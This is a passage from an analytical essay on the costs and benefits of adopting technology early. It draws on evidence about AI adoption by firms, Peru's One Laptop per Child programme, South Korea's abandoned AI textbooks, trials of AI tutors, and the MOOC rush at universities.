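| Network effects | May set the standard | May pick a product that never becomes the standard |
| Experience | Lowers its costs | Learns to use the product well, until a new version makes the skills obsolete |
| Cheap imitation | Loses sales to copies | Has paid the high early price, while later buyers get the cheaper copies |

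Only experience clearly helps both early sellers and early buyers. For buyers, perhaps the most useful lesson from Golder and Tellis is that early sellers often disappear. If nearly half of pioneers stop selling under their original brand, an early buyer may have to change suppliers. It can prepare by keeping its data in a format that other products can read and by avoiding long contracts.

Buyers that compete with one another are in a position more like that of sellers. An online shop that uses AI to answer customers at night may win some of them from a slower rival. But the rival can usually buy the same AI from the same supplier a year later. The early shop keeps its lead only if the customers it won have a reason to stay, or if it has learned something the rival can't quickly copy. Someone who argues that late adopters will lose their markets needs to say which of these applies.

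### How far behind the followers in AI are

Followers among AI companies are now only months behind. The most capable models are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the developer's service or its partners. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download and run.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on a scale that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

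The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the other 29 days passed while no better open-weight model appeared. Earlier releases show no clear trend: Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap longer.

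Other estimates of the gap are similar or somewhat longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI, and calculates 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch's. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in cybersecurity at 6 to 7 months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against comparing models from different years on a single set of tests, because each test reflects what was difficult when it was designed.

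Even a lead of a few months can apparently earn a lot of money if the leader keeps renewing it, as Samsung did with memory chips. Cloutier and colleagues write that two open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that lifted Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. Future earnings are less certain, since investors worry that good, cheap open models will push down prices.

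A firm that only wants to use AI can download a model in December that is as capable as the best public models of early September. The delay of a few months matters little to most firms, because they take longer than that to train their staff.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of American businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. The question covered only the production of goods and services until November 2025, when the Bureau extended it to any business function, such as marketing or accounting, and the share rose to about 18%. By early October 2026 it was 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

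The Bureau then changed the wording again, replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because an executive order required it (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The new question still mentions the old name, and the share hardly changed, reaching 25.0% in the survey for the second half of October.

Other sources give much higher figures because they ask different firms different questions:

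| Source | Who it covers | What counts as using AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, early October 2026 | A representative sample of American firms with employees | Any use in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | Its own American business customers | Any payment for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
| Survey of executives, published in early 2026 | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |

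The figure for Ramp, which processes companies' card payments and bills, comes from *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). Ramp's customers are not typical American businesses, and many are technology companies. The survey of executives comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026).

The Census figure counts a café with three employees the same as a bank with 50,000. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. By October 2026, Willison's averages of the Census data had reached 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.3% for those with fewer than five. Firms without AI are therefore a large majority of the smallest firms but a shrinking majority of large ones.

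Many firms that use AI don't use it much. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of them used it in three or fewer business functions. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues averaged 1.5 hours of AI use a week. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, though they expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. So by their own account, most early users had not yet gained much that a late adopter would have missed. These answers predate the models of autumn 2026, which can do far more, so they are a poor guide to what firms would lose by waiting from now on.

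### Ramp's comparison of early and later adopters

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, offer the most direct evidence that early adopters of generative AI pull ahead. They linked Ramp's payment records for 21,559 American firms to employment data from Revelio Labs, which collects online career profiles. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three consecutive months. They grouped adopters by spending per employee in those three months and compared each firm with others that had not yet adopted but would later do so at a similar level of spending.

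| | Never adopted | Light adopters | Heavy adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average number of employees before adoption | 104 | 193 | 27 |
| Typical growth in staff in the year before | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Monthly AI spending per employee | – | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Staff over the next two years, against later adopters | – | 0.6% lower | 10.2% higher |

The difference in the number of employees is too small to distinguish from zero for light adopters, who make up 70% of the total. Among heavy adopters, it grew from about 7% after six months to 21% after a year. This delay fits the J-curve, though the number of employees is not a measure of productivity. The gain was statistically significant only among software, internet and media companies.

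The main problem is selection. Heavy adopters were small companies that were already growing quickly, and 34% of adopters had venture capital funding, compared with 9.5% of firms that never adopted. A start-up that has just raised money may hire people and buy AI at the same time, without either causing the other. Comparing early adopters with later ones removes some of this difference but probably not all of it. Heavy adopters' staff numbers differed significantly from the comparison group's in 3 of the 11 pre-adoption months tested.

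Survivor bias may also affect the result. Kharazian and colleagues count a firm in a given month only if it has at least five employees and spends at least $5,000 through Ramp. A start-up that spends heavily on AI and then collapses drops out of the data instead of lowering the average. If such collapses are more common among heavy adopters than among firms still waiting, the estimated gain is too high.

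The companies behind the study also have a commercial interest in the subject. Two of its three authors work for Ramp, which handles payments to AI suppliers, and the third works for Revelio Labs. They go beyond their evidence when they advise young people choosing between similar employers to pick the one that uses AI. But they also report that light spending on AI brought no gain, which gives firms little reason to buy just a few subscriptions.

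Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that firms which adopt later stay behind. Later adopters serve as a comparison only until they adopt, so the study measures how far the early firms got ahead while the others were still waiting. To find out whether the gap closes, Kharazian and colleagues would have to follow both groups for some years after the later firms adopted, and compare them at the same date.

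## School systems that moved early: laptops, web lessons and AI textbooks

For more than a century, inventors and officials have promised that a new machine would transform schools. Thomas Edison dismissed schoolbooks in 1913, and in 1922 he declared that film would soon replace them all, claiming that text was 2% efficient and film 100%. American broadcasters of the 1930s hoped radio would bring the best teachers into every classroom. In the 1950s and 1960s the Ford Foundation, an American charity, paid for televised lessons, partly to make up for a shortage of teachers. In the same years the psychologist B. F. Skinner promoted teaching machines, boxes that showed a pupil one question at a time and revealed the answer as soon as the pupil responded. He hoped they would free teachers from drilling and marking.

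Schools still have textbooks, and teachers still mark students' work. The historian Larry Cuban found in *Teachers and Machines* (1986) that most teachers had used film, radio and television only occasionally. Forecasts of technological change in schools continued anyway. In *Why schools keep losing the technology bet*, Piper (2026) recalls that a prominent 2008 book argued half of all high school classes would move fully online, at a third of the cost.

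Film could have fallen far short of Edison's promise and still helped pupils. But Justin Reich writes in Stuff, a South African technology magazine, that he has never found a country, state or municipality that adopted a new digital technology rapidly and saw lasting benefits for its pupils. He adds that the first countries to connect their classrooms to the internet don't stand out in economic growth or education.

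This shows only that one expert could not find an example, and a good one would be hard to recognise because the countries that connected their schools first were mostly rich already. The evidence from Peru is much better, because researchers there chose by lottery which schools would get the technology first.

### One Laptop per Child

In 2005 a team from the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced plans for a $100 laptop for children in poor regions. The team, whose project was called One Laptop per Child, wanted every child aged 6 to 12 to own one and expected children to learn by exploring and working together. The project's website gave teachers little advice on using the laptops in lessons.

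*Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2012) reports that governments ended up paying about $200 per laptop. Low-income countries were then spending $48 a year on each primary pupil, and Peru was spending $438. Peru still became the biggest buyer, with 902,000 laptops, or about $180 million at $200 each, before training or repairs.

Peru's government loaded each laptop with about 200 books and 39 programs, including a word processor, puzzles and music software. The books alone could have made a difference, since only 26% of pupils in schools without the programme had more than five books at home. Most of the schools in the study had no internet connection.

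Cristia and colleagues compared 209 poor rural schools that received laptops with 110 that didn't. After about 15 months, the laptop schools had 1.18 computers per pupil and the others had 0.12. In the laptop schools, 82% of pupils had used a computer at school in the previous week, compared with 26% in the others. But maths and language scores differed by 0.003 standard deviations (SD), the unit researchers use to compare effects on test scores. A gain of 0.2 SD, which is sizeable in schooling, would move an average pupil up about 8 places in a group of 100, and a gain of 0.03 SD would move them up about one.

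The estimate had a margin of error of about 0.1 SD either way, so the laptops could still have had a modest effect. Pupils with laptops also scored 0.11 SD higher on tests of reasoning, verbal fluency and processing speed, equal to about five months of normal progress, though this difference could easily be due to chance. In two smaller studies without a lottery, pupils in Uruguay's programme did better in both maths and language, while those in Nepal's did no better in maths and worse in language.

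There were several reasons why the laptops might not have helped. Pupils spent no more time on homework and read no more than before. Computer logs showed that they often used the laptops for games, music, calculators and recording sound and video. The laptops had little software tied to the maths and language curriculum, and teachers had no clear instructions about which activities suited which lesson. Peru would not replace lost or badly damaged laptops, so some head teachers kept the laptops at school, and some parents refused to have them at home in case they had to pay. Only about 40% of pupils had taken a laptop home in the week before the survey.

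Supporters could reasonably reply that 15 months is too short, because teachers might need years to work out how to use laptops in class, just as mill owners and factory managers needed years to reorganise production. *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) tested this by following 531 rural schools for ten years. The lottery had assigned 296 schools to the programme and 235 to the comparison group. The table draws on two summaries by the same team, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (2026) and VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025).

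| Outcome | Pupils in laptop schools compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Maths and reading tests in second grade, 2009–2016 | No clear difference; the data rule out gains above 0.05 SD in maths and 0.03 SD in reading |
| Later exams, up to eighth grade | No clear difference |
| Moving up to the next grade each year | 1 percentage point lower |
| Finishing primary school on time | 2.1 points lower, but possibly by chance |
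| Applying to university on time | 2.2 points lower, but possibly by chance |
| Finishing primary or secondary school, or entering university | No clear difference |
| Skill with the programme's own laptop | 0.4 SD higher |
| Skill with the internet | No difference |
| Reasoning and other cognitive skills | No difference |

The lower rate of moving up a grade is the only sign of harm with much support, but it is barely significant after Cueto and colleagues adjust for testing several outcomes. The early gain in reasoning did not reappear. The effect on test scores did not grow over the years either, as it would have if teachers had simply needed time.

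Time doesn't help if teachers never begin to change their lessons. Teachers in the programme were meant to attend a 40-hour course, and they were 35 percentage points more likely than other teachers to have had training. But they were no better with computers afterwards, and they used them in class only slightly more. Persistence seems to have worked better with internet access in primary schools in the same country, Peru. VoxDev cites research by Lakdawala and colleagues that found little effect on learning in the first year but a growing one later, so an evaluation after 12 months would have understated the benefit.

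Peru's government began sending some laptops to the comparison schools in 2011, and by 2019 they had 0.4 per pupil, while laptops in the other group broke or went missing. The shrinking gap in access could have hidden a small benefit, but Cueto and colleagues got the same results for the early years, when the gap was widest.

The schools that lost the laptop lottery were as poor and remote as the winners, so poverty can't explain any difference between the groups. Leaving them out saved the government about $200 per pupil, or nearly half a year's spending on primary education, plus the cost of training. Their pupils missed learning to use a laptop made specially for the programme, but those skills carried over only slightly to desktop computers and not at all to the internet. A government that had waited for the 15-month results before ordering 902,000 machines would have kept most of the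 money and lost no measurable learning.

Rich countries have no equally good experiment. Piper reports that 88% of American public schools now say they give each child a laptop or tablet, while American pupils do worse in reading and maths than in 2015. This isn't evidence that laptops lowered scores, because much else has happened since then, including a pandemic. She also cites a finding by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, that countries which invested heavily in school computers saw no appreciable improvement.

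### Software that did raise scores

Computers have helped pupils most when schools used them for a specific job. Mindspark, an Indian program, tests what each child can do and sets exercises at that level, even if it is several years below the child's grade. Karthik Muralidharan, Abhijeet Singh and Alejandro Ganimian used a lottery to offer free places at after-school centres in Delhi that combined the software with small-group teaching. Their paper, *Disrupting Education?* (2019), reports that the winners gained 0.37 standard deviations in maths and 0.23 in Hindi in four and a half months.

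These are large gains, and children who had to wait for a programme like this lost something valuable. But part of the gain must come from the extra hours and the teachers. The Delhi pupils were also often far behind the curriculum, so they may have been learning little from ordinary lessons.

Typical use of good software achieves much less. Khan Academy, an American charity, offers free exercises and videos online. American school districts can license a version that places pupils according to their latest test results. *Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (2026) covers more than 200,000 pupils in such districts over three years. Classes used the program for 11 minutes a week on average, or 6.6 hours a year, and gained 0.031 SD in maths. At the recommended 30 minutes a week, the projected gain is 0.085 SD.

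The study compared the same teachers in years when their classes used the program more and less, rather than assigning classes by lottery. Teachers might have improved in other ways in the years of heavier use, but Yamkovenko explains in *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms* that reading scores did not rise with use of the maths program, as they probably would have if teaching had improved in general. Yamkovenko works for Khan Academy, which makes the small gain of 0.03 SD more believable, since an organisation exaggerating the effect of its own product would probably report a larger one.

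The same platform did far better in India. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026), in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, studied 83 government boarding schools in the state of Uttar Pradesh. The programme set aside time for practice each week, supervised the sessions and coordinated the exercises with teachers. Use rose from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week, and maths scores rose by almost half an SD in 31 weeks. Pupils practised for about 21 extra hours in total, and each hour raised scores roughly five times as much as in the American study. The supervision may have made pupils use the time better, or the Indian pupils may have had more to gain.

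The loss from waiting therefore depends mostly on how a school would have used the software. An American district that would have used it for 11 minutes a week gave up a gain of about 0.03 SD in its pupils' maths scores by delaying the licence for a year. An Indian state that delayed the supervised version gave up a gain about 15 times as large. Later adopters can copy the timetable and the supervision, which are probably harder to get right than the software.

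Devices may also be worth having in an emergency. When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, systems whose pupils already had laptops at home did not have to buy them in a hurry. But the closures also exposed weak internet connections, unprepared teachers and platforms that did not work together, according to *From Korea to LAC*, a report for the Inter-American Development Bank by Yi, Park and colleagues (2026). Peru's laptops had gone to schools that mostly had no internet, and many had broken by 2020. They were probably of little use for remote lessons, although the ten-year study ended in 2019 and so cannot confirm this.

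Rich school systems were more likely to have devices in 2020, but their pupils were also more likely to have a quiet room and parents working from home, which makes the devices look more useful than they were. Even so, systems that had deliberately put off buying devices had somewhat less protection when schools closed. A system can get much of this protection from a reliable connection and practised teachers, and buy cheaper devices later.

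### Twenty years of teaching the wrong way to check a website

Early adoption can also go wrong when schools have almost nothing to buy. In 2003, Reich began teaching high school pupils to search the web. Library experts had developed checklists for judging whether to trust a site, the best known of which was the CRAAP test. Pupils checked how recent a page was, who had written it and whether it had proper references. Teachers told them to avoid Wikipedia and to prefer .org addresses to .com ones, even though anybody could register a .org address.

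According to Reich, the first peer-reviewed article showing a better method came out in 2019. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 students judge unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on a page and study it closely, so an official-looking logo or a well-chosen address often fooled them. The fact-checkers almost immediately opened new tabs to see what other sources said about the site, and they reached better conclusions in a fraction of the time. Wineburg and McGrew called this "lateral reading". The checklist does the opposite, because it keeps pupils on a page that the site's owner controls.

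The study observed people who already had these habits, so it did not by itself prove that teachers can pass them on to teenagers. It did show that reading a single page closely is a poor defence, even for people with doctorates.

An individual school could hardly have waited for better evidence, since a pupil who was 14 in 2003 was 30 by 2019. The web, an arrival technology, had already reached pupils at home. A school that taught nothing about it would have spared them some bad advice but left them to guess without any good advice.

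The school system could have done much better. A study comparing the checklists with what skilled people do needed only 45 people, some computers and a set of websites, and researchers could have run it in 2003. Instead, the checklists spread to millions of pupils without that comparison. Changing course was also easy once the evidence arrived, since a teacher only had to change a lesson. Reich fears that current courses in "AI literacy" rest on evidence no better than the checklists had, and thinks solid research on them will take a decade or more.

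### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea chose to adopt AI textbooks early and nationwide. In June 2023 its education ministry announced that AI-powered digital textbooks would enter maths, English and computing lessons in March 2025, and most other subjects by 2028. The software would analyse each pupil's level and pace, set suitable exercises and report to the teacher. The ministry hoped this would help struggling pupils and make families less dependent on *hagwons*, the expensive private schools where many Korean children study in the evening.

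The plan attracted praise before it had any results. The World Bank's *Teachers are leading an AI revolution in Korean classrooms* described a budget of about $0.74 billion over three years for training that was expected to prepare teachers to lead the change. In a December 2024 survey of 2,626 teachers by the Korean Teachers and Education Workers Union, 98.5% called the training insufficient, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down on AI education*. The union had gone to court against the programme, so its respondents were probably not typical, but the result still suggests that many teachers felt unprepared.

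The timetable was very short. The lawmaker Kang Kyung-sook, an opponent of the plan, told parliament that a printed textbook takes 18 months to develop, nine to review and six to prepare for use, as Rest of World, a news site about technology outside the West, reports. The AI textbooks got twelve, three and three. State auditors later criticised the process in detail. The Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection* summarises their findings:

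- The ministry settled on the plan in seven internal meetings, without asking pupils, parents or teachers whether the textbooks should be compulsory or when they should start.
- It ran no pilot.
- It invited publishers to develop the textbooks in August 2023 but gave them key technical standards only in December, so they had to redesign their systems.
- It did not properly estimate the subscription fees, and told local education offices to pay them without consulting them first.

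In January 2025, two months before the launch, the ministry dropped the mandate and let each school decide for a year whether to use the books. In the first semester, 37% of schools signed up. Pupils complained of technical problems that held up lessons, and a maths teacher told Rest of World that the books were clearly rushed. A primary school teacher near Seoul liked them because they saved time and helped weaker pupils, but blamed the rush for the programme's failure.

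Even in the schools that signed up, an average of only 8.1% of pupils used the textbooks on more than ten days between March and May 2025, and 60% never logged in. The auditors surveyed 513 maths and English teachers, and 85.5% had never used the textbooks or had stopped using them. The most common reason, given by 53% of those who weren't using them, was that the product was just a digital copy of the paper textbook with no great benefit.

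These figures cover only the first three months, when new systems usually do badly. Some teachers might have returned to the books after the technical faults were fixed, and publishers might have improved the software in response to complaints. But most teachers said they saw nothing in the software worth learning to use, and more practice with the books would not have solved that problem.

Politics also helped end the programme. The AI textbooks were a flagship policy of the conservative president Yoon Suk Yeol, who declared martial law in December 2024. Parliament impeached him, and he lost office in April 2025. His successor, Lee Jae-myung, had campaigned on reversing the policy. On 4 August 2025 the Democratic Party, now in government, passed a law that limited the legal definition of a textbook to printed books and e-books, which excluded the AI software. Schools could still choose the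 software as extra material, but they lost the funding for subscriptions because it no longer counted as a textbook, as Choi (2025) explains in *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*. Rest of World reports that the share of schools using the textbooks fell to 19% in the semester that began in September.

Use of the textbooks had followed party lines from the start. In Daegu, where Yoon had won about 75% of the vote, 98% of schools used an AI textbook in at least one subject, compared with 8% in liberal Sejong. A publisher's executive blamed the collapse on politics, and the change of president did matter a great deal. The Democratic Party had passed a similar bill in 2024, but the acting president vetoed it. Lee was not going to veto the second one.

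Even so, politics doesn't explain why most pupils at schools that had chosen to take part never logged in. Without the martial law crisis, Korea would probably have kept the textbooks longer, and perhaps made them compulsory again. But they would still have been rushed, and most of the surveyed teachers did not want to use them.

Herald Business' *Publishers sue state over AI textbook reversal* puts public spending on preparations at 1.41 trillion won (about $1 billion) from 2023 to 2025. The industry estimates that publishers invested another 800 billion won. The reversal did prevent further spending. The ministry had forecast subscription fees of 542 billion won for 2026, 863 billion for 2027 and 1.07 trillion for 2028, a total of about 2.5 trillion won, which is far more than it had spent when the programme collapsed. Continuing because of the money already spent would have been a sunk-cost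 mistake.

Some of the money also bought things that schools kept. Yi and colleagues report that South Korea had 0.85 devices per pupil in 2025, up from about 0.33 in 2022, and wireless internet in classrooms across the country. Schools can use these with any software, including better AI tools than those of 2025, so the devices were a more flexible purchase than a textbook contract. However, Peru's experience suggests that devices alone are unlikely to help much.

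In June 2026 more than ten AI textbook publishers sued the education ministry for about 200 billion won ($129 million) in damages. Two of the firms thought to have lost the most, Chunjae Education and Mirae N, are preparing separate suits, according to Hong (2026) in *AI textbook publishers sue government for damages, three years after policy launch*. Publishers also filed a constitutional complaint in November 2025 and expect to wait at least two years for a ruling. They have lost their first cases, which were on narrower points. In July 2026 the Seoul Administrative Court dismissed a challenge to the switch from a mandate to school choice, and the publishers considered an appeal, as Edaily reports in *'AIDT' 선택 도입 취소소송 1심 각하* (2026). In August the court dismissed a suit over textbook fees, according to Park Min-kyung (2026) in *법원, 천재교과서 'AI 디지털교과서 이용료 고시' 소송 각하*.

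By the end of November 2026 the industry was still shrinking. Park Jong-jin (2026), in *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접*, writes that publishers had laid off developers and cut hiring. In the first nine months of 2026, the publisher Visang Education spent 37% less on research than a year earlier and i-Scream Media spent 66% less, although both had higher sales and profits. The ministry had not published a new plan for the industry since September 2023. Korean firms worry that they will fall behind competitors in China and Singapore. An early start followed by a reversal may have left these producers weaker than a slower start would have.

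School systems in other countries that held back saved the cost of a programme like Korea's. They also learned from Korea's experience, including the need to set technical standards before inviting bids. It is much harder to say what they lost, because Korea never measured whether the textbooks helped pupils learn. A pilot with a comparison group would have shown this. The few pupils who used the books regularly may have benefited.

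### What trials of AI tutors have found

While Korea was preparing a national launch, researchers elsewhere were testing AI tutors on much smaller groups. These tutors use large language models, so a pupil can ask a question in ordinary words and get an explanation of a particular mistake. Older software could only show hints written in advance.

In one of the first large trials, Bastani and colleagues gave some of 839 Turkish high school pupils access to GPT-4 while they practised maths, either as an ordinary chatbot or in a version that acted as a tutor. In its summary of the trial, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved more practice problems but then scored 0.19 SD lower than the comparison group in an exam without AI. Pupils with the tutor version scored almost the same as the comparison group. Most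 pupils could already get the ordinary chatbot at home.

Results for tutors with proper safeguards look better. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the education company Eedi tested a model called LearnLM with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Human tutors checked every message before it went out and approved 76.4% with at most a tiny edit. The pupils did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors. This shows that the model can write good explanations, but it is weaker evidence for how well a tutor would work without a human checker. The pupils also believed they were talking to a person, which may have made them try harder.

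*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes other encouraging trials. Pupils in eleven Ghanaian schools who spent two sessions a week with a maths tutor on WhatsApp gained about 0.36 standard deviations. Harvard students learned about twice as much physics from a specially built AI tutor as from a well-designed class, at least on a test straight afterwards. Nearly all these trials were short, and in most of them someone other than the student made sure the student talked to the AI.

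Oreopoulos and Low's own trial is closer to what happens when a school district buys an AI tutor. It covered 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, in the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. Pupils behind in maths already attended a daily catch-up session of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, one or two of the three grades were picked by lottery to use Khan Academy in these sessions, together with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. The other grades continued with small-group teaching, worksheets and other maths software without an AI tutor.

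Pupils in the chosen grades gained 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. For those who stayed in the catch-up sessions throughout the second year, the estimated gain is 0.14 SD. The licence costs about $15 a pupil per year, while intensive human tutoring produces gains of 0.2 to 0.4 SD but costs several thousand dollars. On one of the stricter statistical checks, the result narrowly misses the usual significance threshold. The gains were also measured on a test that Khan Academy uses to choose pupils' exercises, so the state exam, whose results were not yet available in August 2026, will be a fairer check.

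The AI may have contributed nothing, because the gains were about as large as Khan Academy's exercises produce without it. Almost every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil sent it no messages on two thirds of the days they practised. Pupils seldom asked for help right after making a mistake, and only about one message in seven contained a maths question or a step of reasoning. Other trials have also found low use. LA School Report describes a different AI tutoring programme in which pupils averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although the schools expected two 30-minute sessions.

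Most pupils in both Korea and Tennessee hardly used the AI they had. Korea had spent about $1 billion by the time it found this out, whereas Tennessee spent $15 a pupil in a few dozen school grades and kept a programme that works.

The Tennessee trial also contains a small test of starting late. Use of the program roughly doubled between the two years, and nearly all the gains came in the second, which looks like learning by doing. In an exploratory analysis, pupils who first got the program in the second year ended that year about 0.22 SD ahead of those who never had it, while pupils who had it in both years ended up only about 0.09 SD ahead. The groups are small, and pupils who did well left the catch-up sessions, so the figures may overstate how well the late starters did. Still, there is no sign that pupils who started a year later fell behind. They probably benefited from what their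 schools had learned in the first year.

A common objection to such trials is that AI changes faster than researchers can test it. In January 2026, midway through the second year, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo to open automatically on the exercise page. It later redesigned the tutor again because pupils were not asking for help. Newer models may hold pupils' attention better. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found the most promising results when the AI was part of an exercise that pupils had to master before moving on, though the gains on a later test were only marginally significant.

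Trials can also be faster. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes small trials that teachers ran on Medly, an AI tutor for the written questions in British science exams taken at 16. The teachers assigned some pupils to Medly and left others to revise as usual. A school can run such a comparison within a single exam season and repeat it when the software changes.

South Korea could have done something similar in 2025 by giving the finished textbooks to a few hundred schools chosen at random and making the rest wait until 2026. If the textbooks had worked as well as the Tennessee programme, the waiting pupils would have missed a gain of 0.06 to 0.08 SD in maths. If pupils had used them as little as they did in the spring of 2025, most of those waiting would have missed nothing.

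## Universities and the rush into massive open online courses

In 2012 some of the best-known American universities began to offer massive open online courses (MOOCs), which were free and open to anyone. A typical MOOC combined short video lectures with exercises that a computer could mark, so one professor could teach 100,000 people for little more than it cost to teach 1,000. In autumn 2011 two Stanford professors had started Coursera, a company that hosted courses for several universities. Harvard and MIT founded a non-profit competitor, edX, in May 2012 and committed $30 million each. The computer scientist Sebastian Thrun ran a third provider, the company Udacity.

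Supporters expected the courses to bring the world's best lecturers to places with few universities. According to *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019), Coursera's co-founder Daphne Koller planned to recruit people who had no access to higher education instead of competing for existing students. The courses would be free, and some learners would pay for certificates. The New York Times columnist David Brooks, quoted in HuffPost, expected the web to do to higher education what it had done to newspapers and magazines. If he was right, a university that waited would lose students as newspapers had lost readers.

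### The University of Virginia in June 2012

The leaders of the University of Virginia's board took these predictions seriously. On 31 May the board's chair, Helen Dragas, emailed her deputy, Mark Kington, a newspaper article about a "coming revolution" in higher education, with the subject line "why we can't afford to wait". Three days later an alumnus warned her that Virginia needed a strategy for online learning or it might "be left behind". Student journalists obtained the emails through a freedom of information request, and The Nation also published their article, under the title *Sullivan Resignation Spotlights Debate About Online Education*.

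On 8 June Dragas and Kington told the president, Teresa Sullivan, that most of the board wanted her gone, and she agreed to resign. Two days later Dragas explained the decision to the university's deans and vice presidents, arguing that elite institutions had "legitimized" online teaching and that the world was "simply moving too fast" for gradual change (*Remarks of Rector Helen Dragas*, 2012).

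Online education was only one of her complaints. She also cited the university's finances, professors' pay and fundraising, according to *College and University Governance* (2013), an investigation by the American Association of University Professors. The "coming tsunami" of online learning was second in a list of ten challenges that she published on 21 June.

Sullivan told the board that online teaching was "no panacea", because it was expensive, earned little and could lower the quality of teaching. The faculty senate passed a vote of no confidence in the board, and about 2,000 people joined a silent rally. The governor threatened to ask for the whole board's resignation unless it settled the matter. On 26 June the board voted unanimously to keep Sullivan.

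Virginia was not as far behind as Dragas feared. Its engineering school had offered a master's degree by distance learning for more than 25 years, at first by satellite, and Coursera had announced its first four partner universities only in April. C-VILLE Weekly's *Is Coursera the key to online learning at UVA?* reports that several of Virginia's business professors visited Coursera on 7 June, the day before the board's leaders confronted Sullivan. eCampus News' *U-Va. deans hatched online plan* (2012) reports that deans discussed joining at a retreat on 8 June. Apparently neither Dragas nor Sullivan knew that the professors had approached Coursera. The university joined in July without paying anything, and four professors began preparing courses for 2013.

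Virginia therefore joined three months after the first partners. Coursera charged no fee and was still signing up universities, so Virginia would probably have lost little except publicity by waiting even a year. The comparison with newspapers was also weak. Readers could get much the same news free online, but students pay for a degree as well as lectures, and the free courses didn't lead to one.

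Dragas was right that online education was growing. *Can Online Delivery Increase Access to Education?* (Goodman, Melkers and Pallais, 2019) cites figures showing that American institutions awarded 75,000 online bachelor's degrees in 2012, up from 4,000 in 2002. But these were still only 5% of all bachelor's degrees, so Virginia had time to plan. Justin Reich, who studied at Virginia, told Times Higher Education in 2019 that events had validated Sullivan's "more cautious long view".

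### San José State and Udacity

San José State University in California went further than Virginia and tried MOOC technology in courses that counted towards a degree. In the spring of 2013 it offered three mathematics courses with Udacity for $150 each, to its own students and to outsiders, including pupils from a high school in a poor area. In July, after more than half of the students had failed, the university and Udacity suspended the courses for the autumn, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *San Jose State will suspend online courses offered with Udacity* (2013). A summer session was already under way.

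The figures below are the share of students who passed, which in algebra and statistics meant a C or better. The spring figures come from Firmin, Schiorring and colleagues (2013), *SJSU+ Augmented Online Learning Environment Pilot Project*, and the summer figures from the Los Angeles Times (2013), *Pass rates up for online classes at San Jose State*.

| Course | In a classroom | Online in spring, San José State students | Online in spring, outsiders | Online in summer, everyone |
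|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remedial maths | 34–54% | 30% | 16% | 30% |
| College algebra | 76% | 50% | 17% | 73% |
| Statistics | 75% | 54% | 47% | 83% |

The classroom figures for algebra and statistics are from the same spring. The university stopped teaching remedial maths in classrooms in 2009, so the classroom figure for that course covers students who repeated it between 2004 and 2009. The comparison is reasonable because every San José State student in the online version had already failed once. The numbers are small, though. In algebra, the 50% means that eight of 16 students passed.

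Firmin and colleagues point out that the pilot deliberately enrolled students who tend to do badly online. They found that the number of problem sets a student handed in was the best predictor of passing. Of the students who did fewer than the median number, 10% passed, compared with 56% of the rest. Some struggling students did not know that Udacity offered online help.

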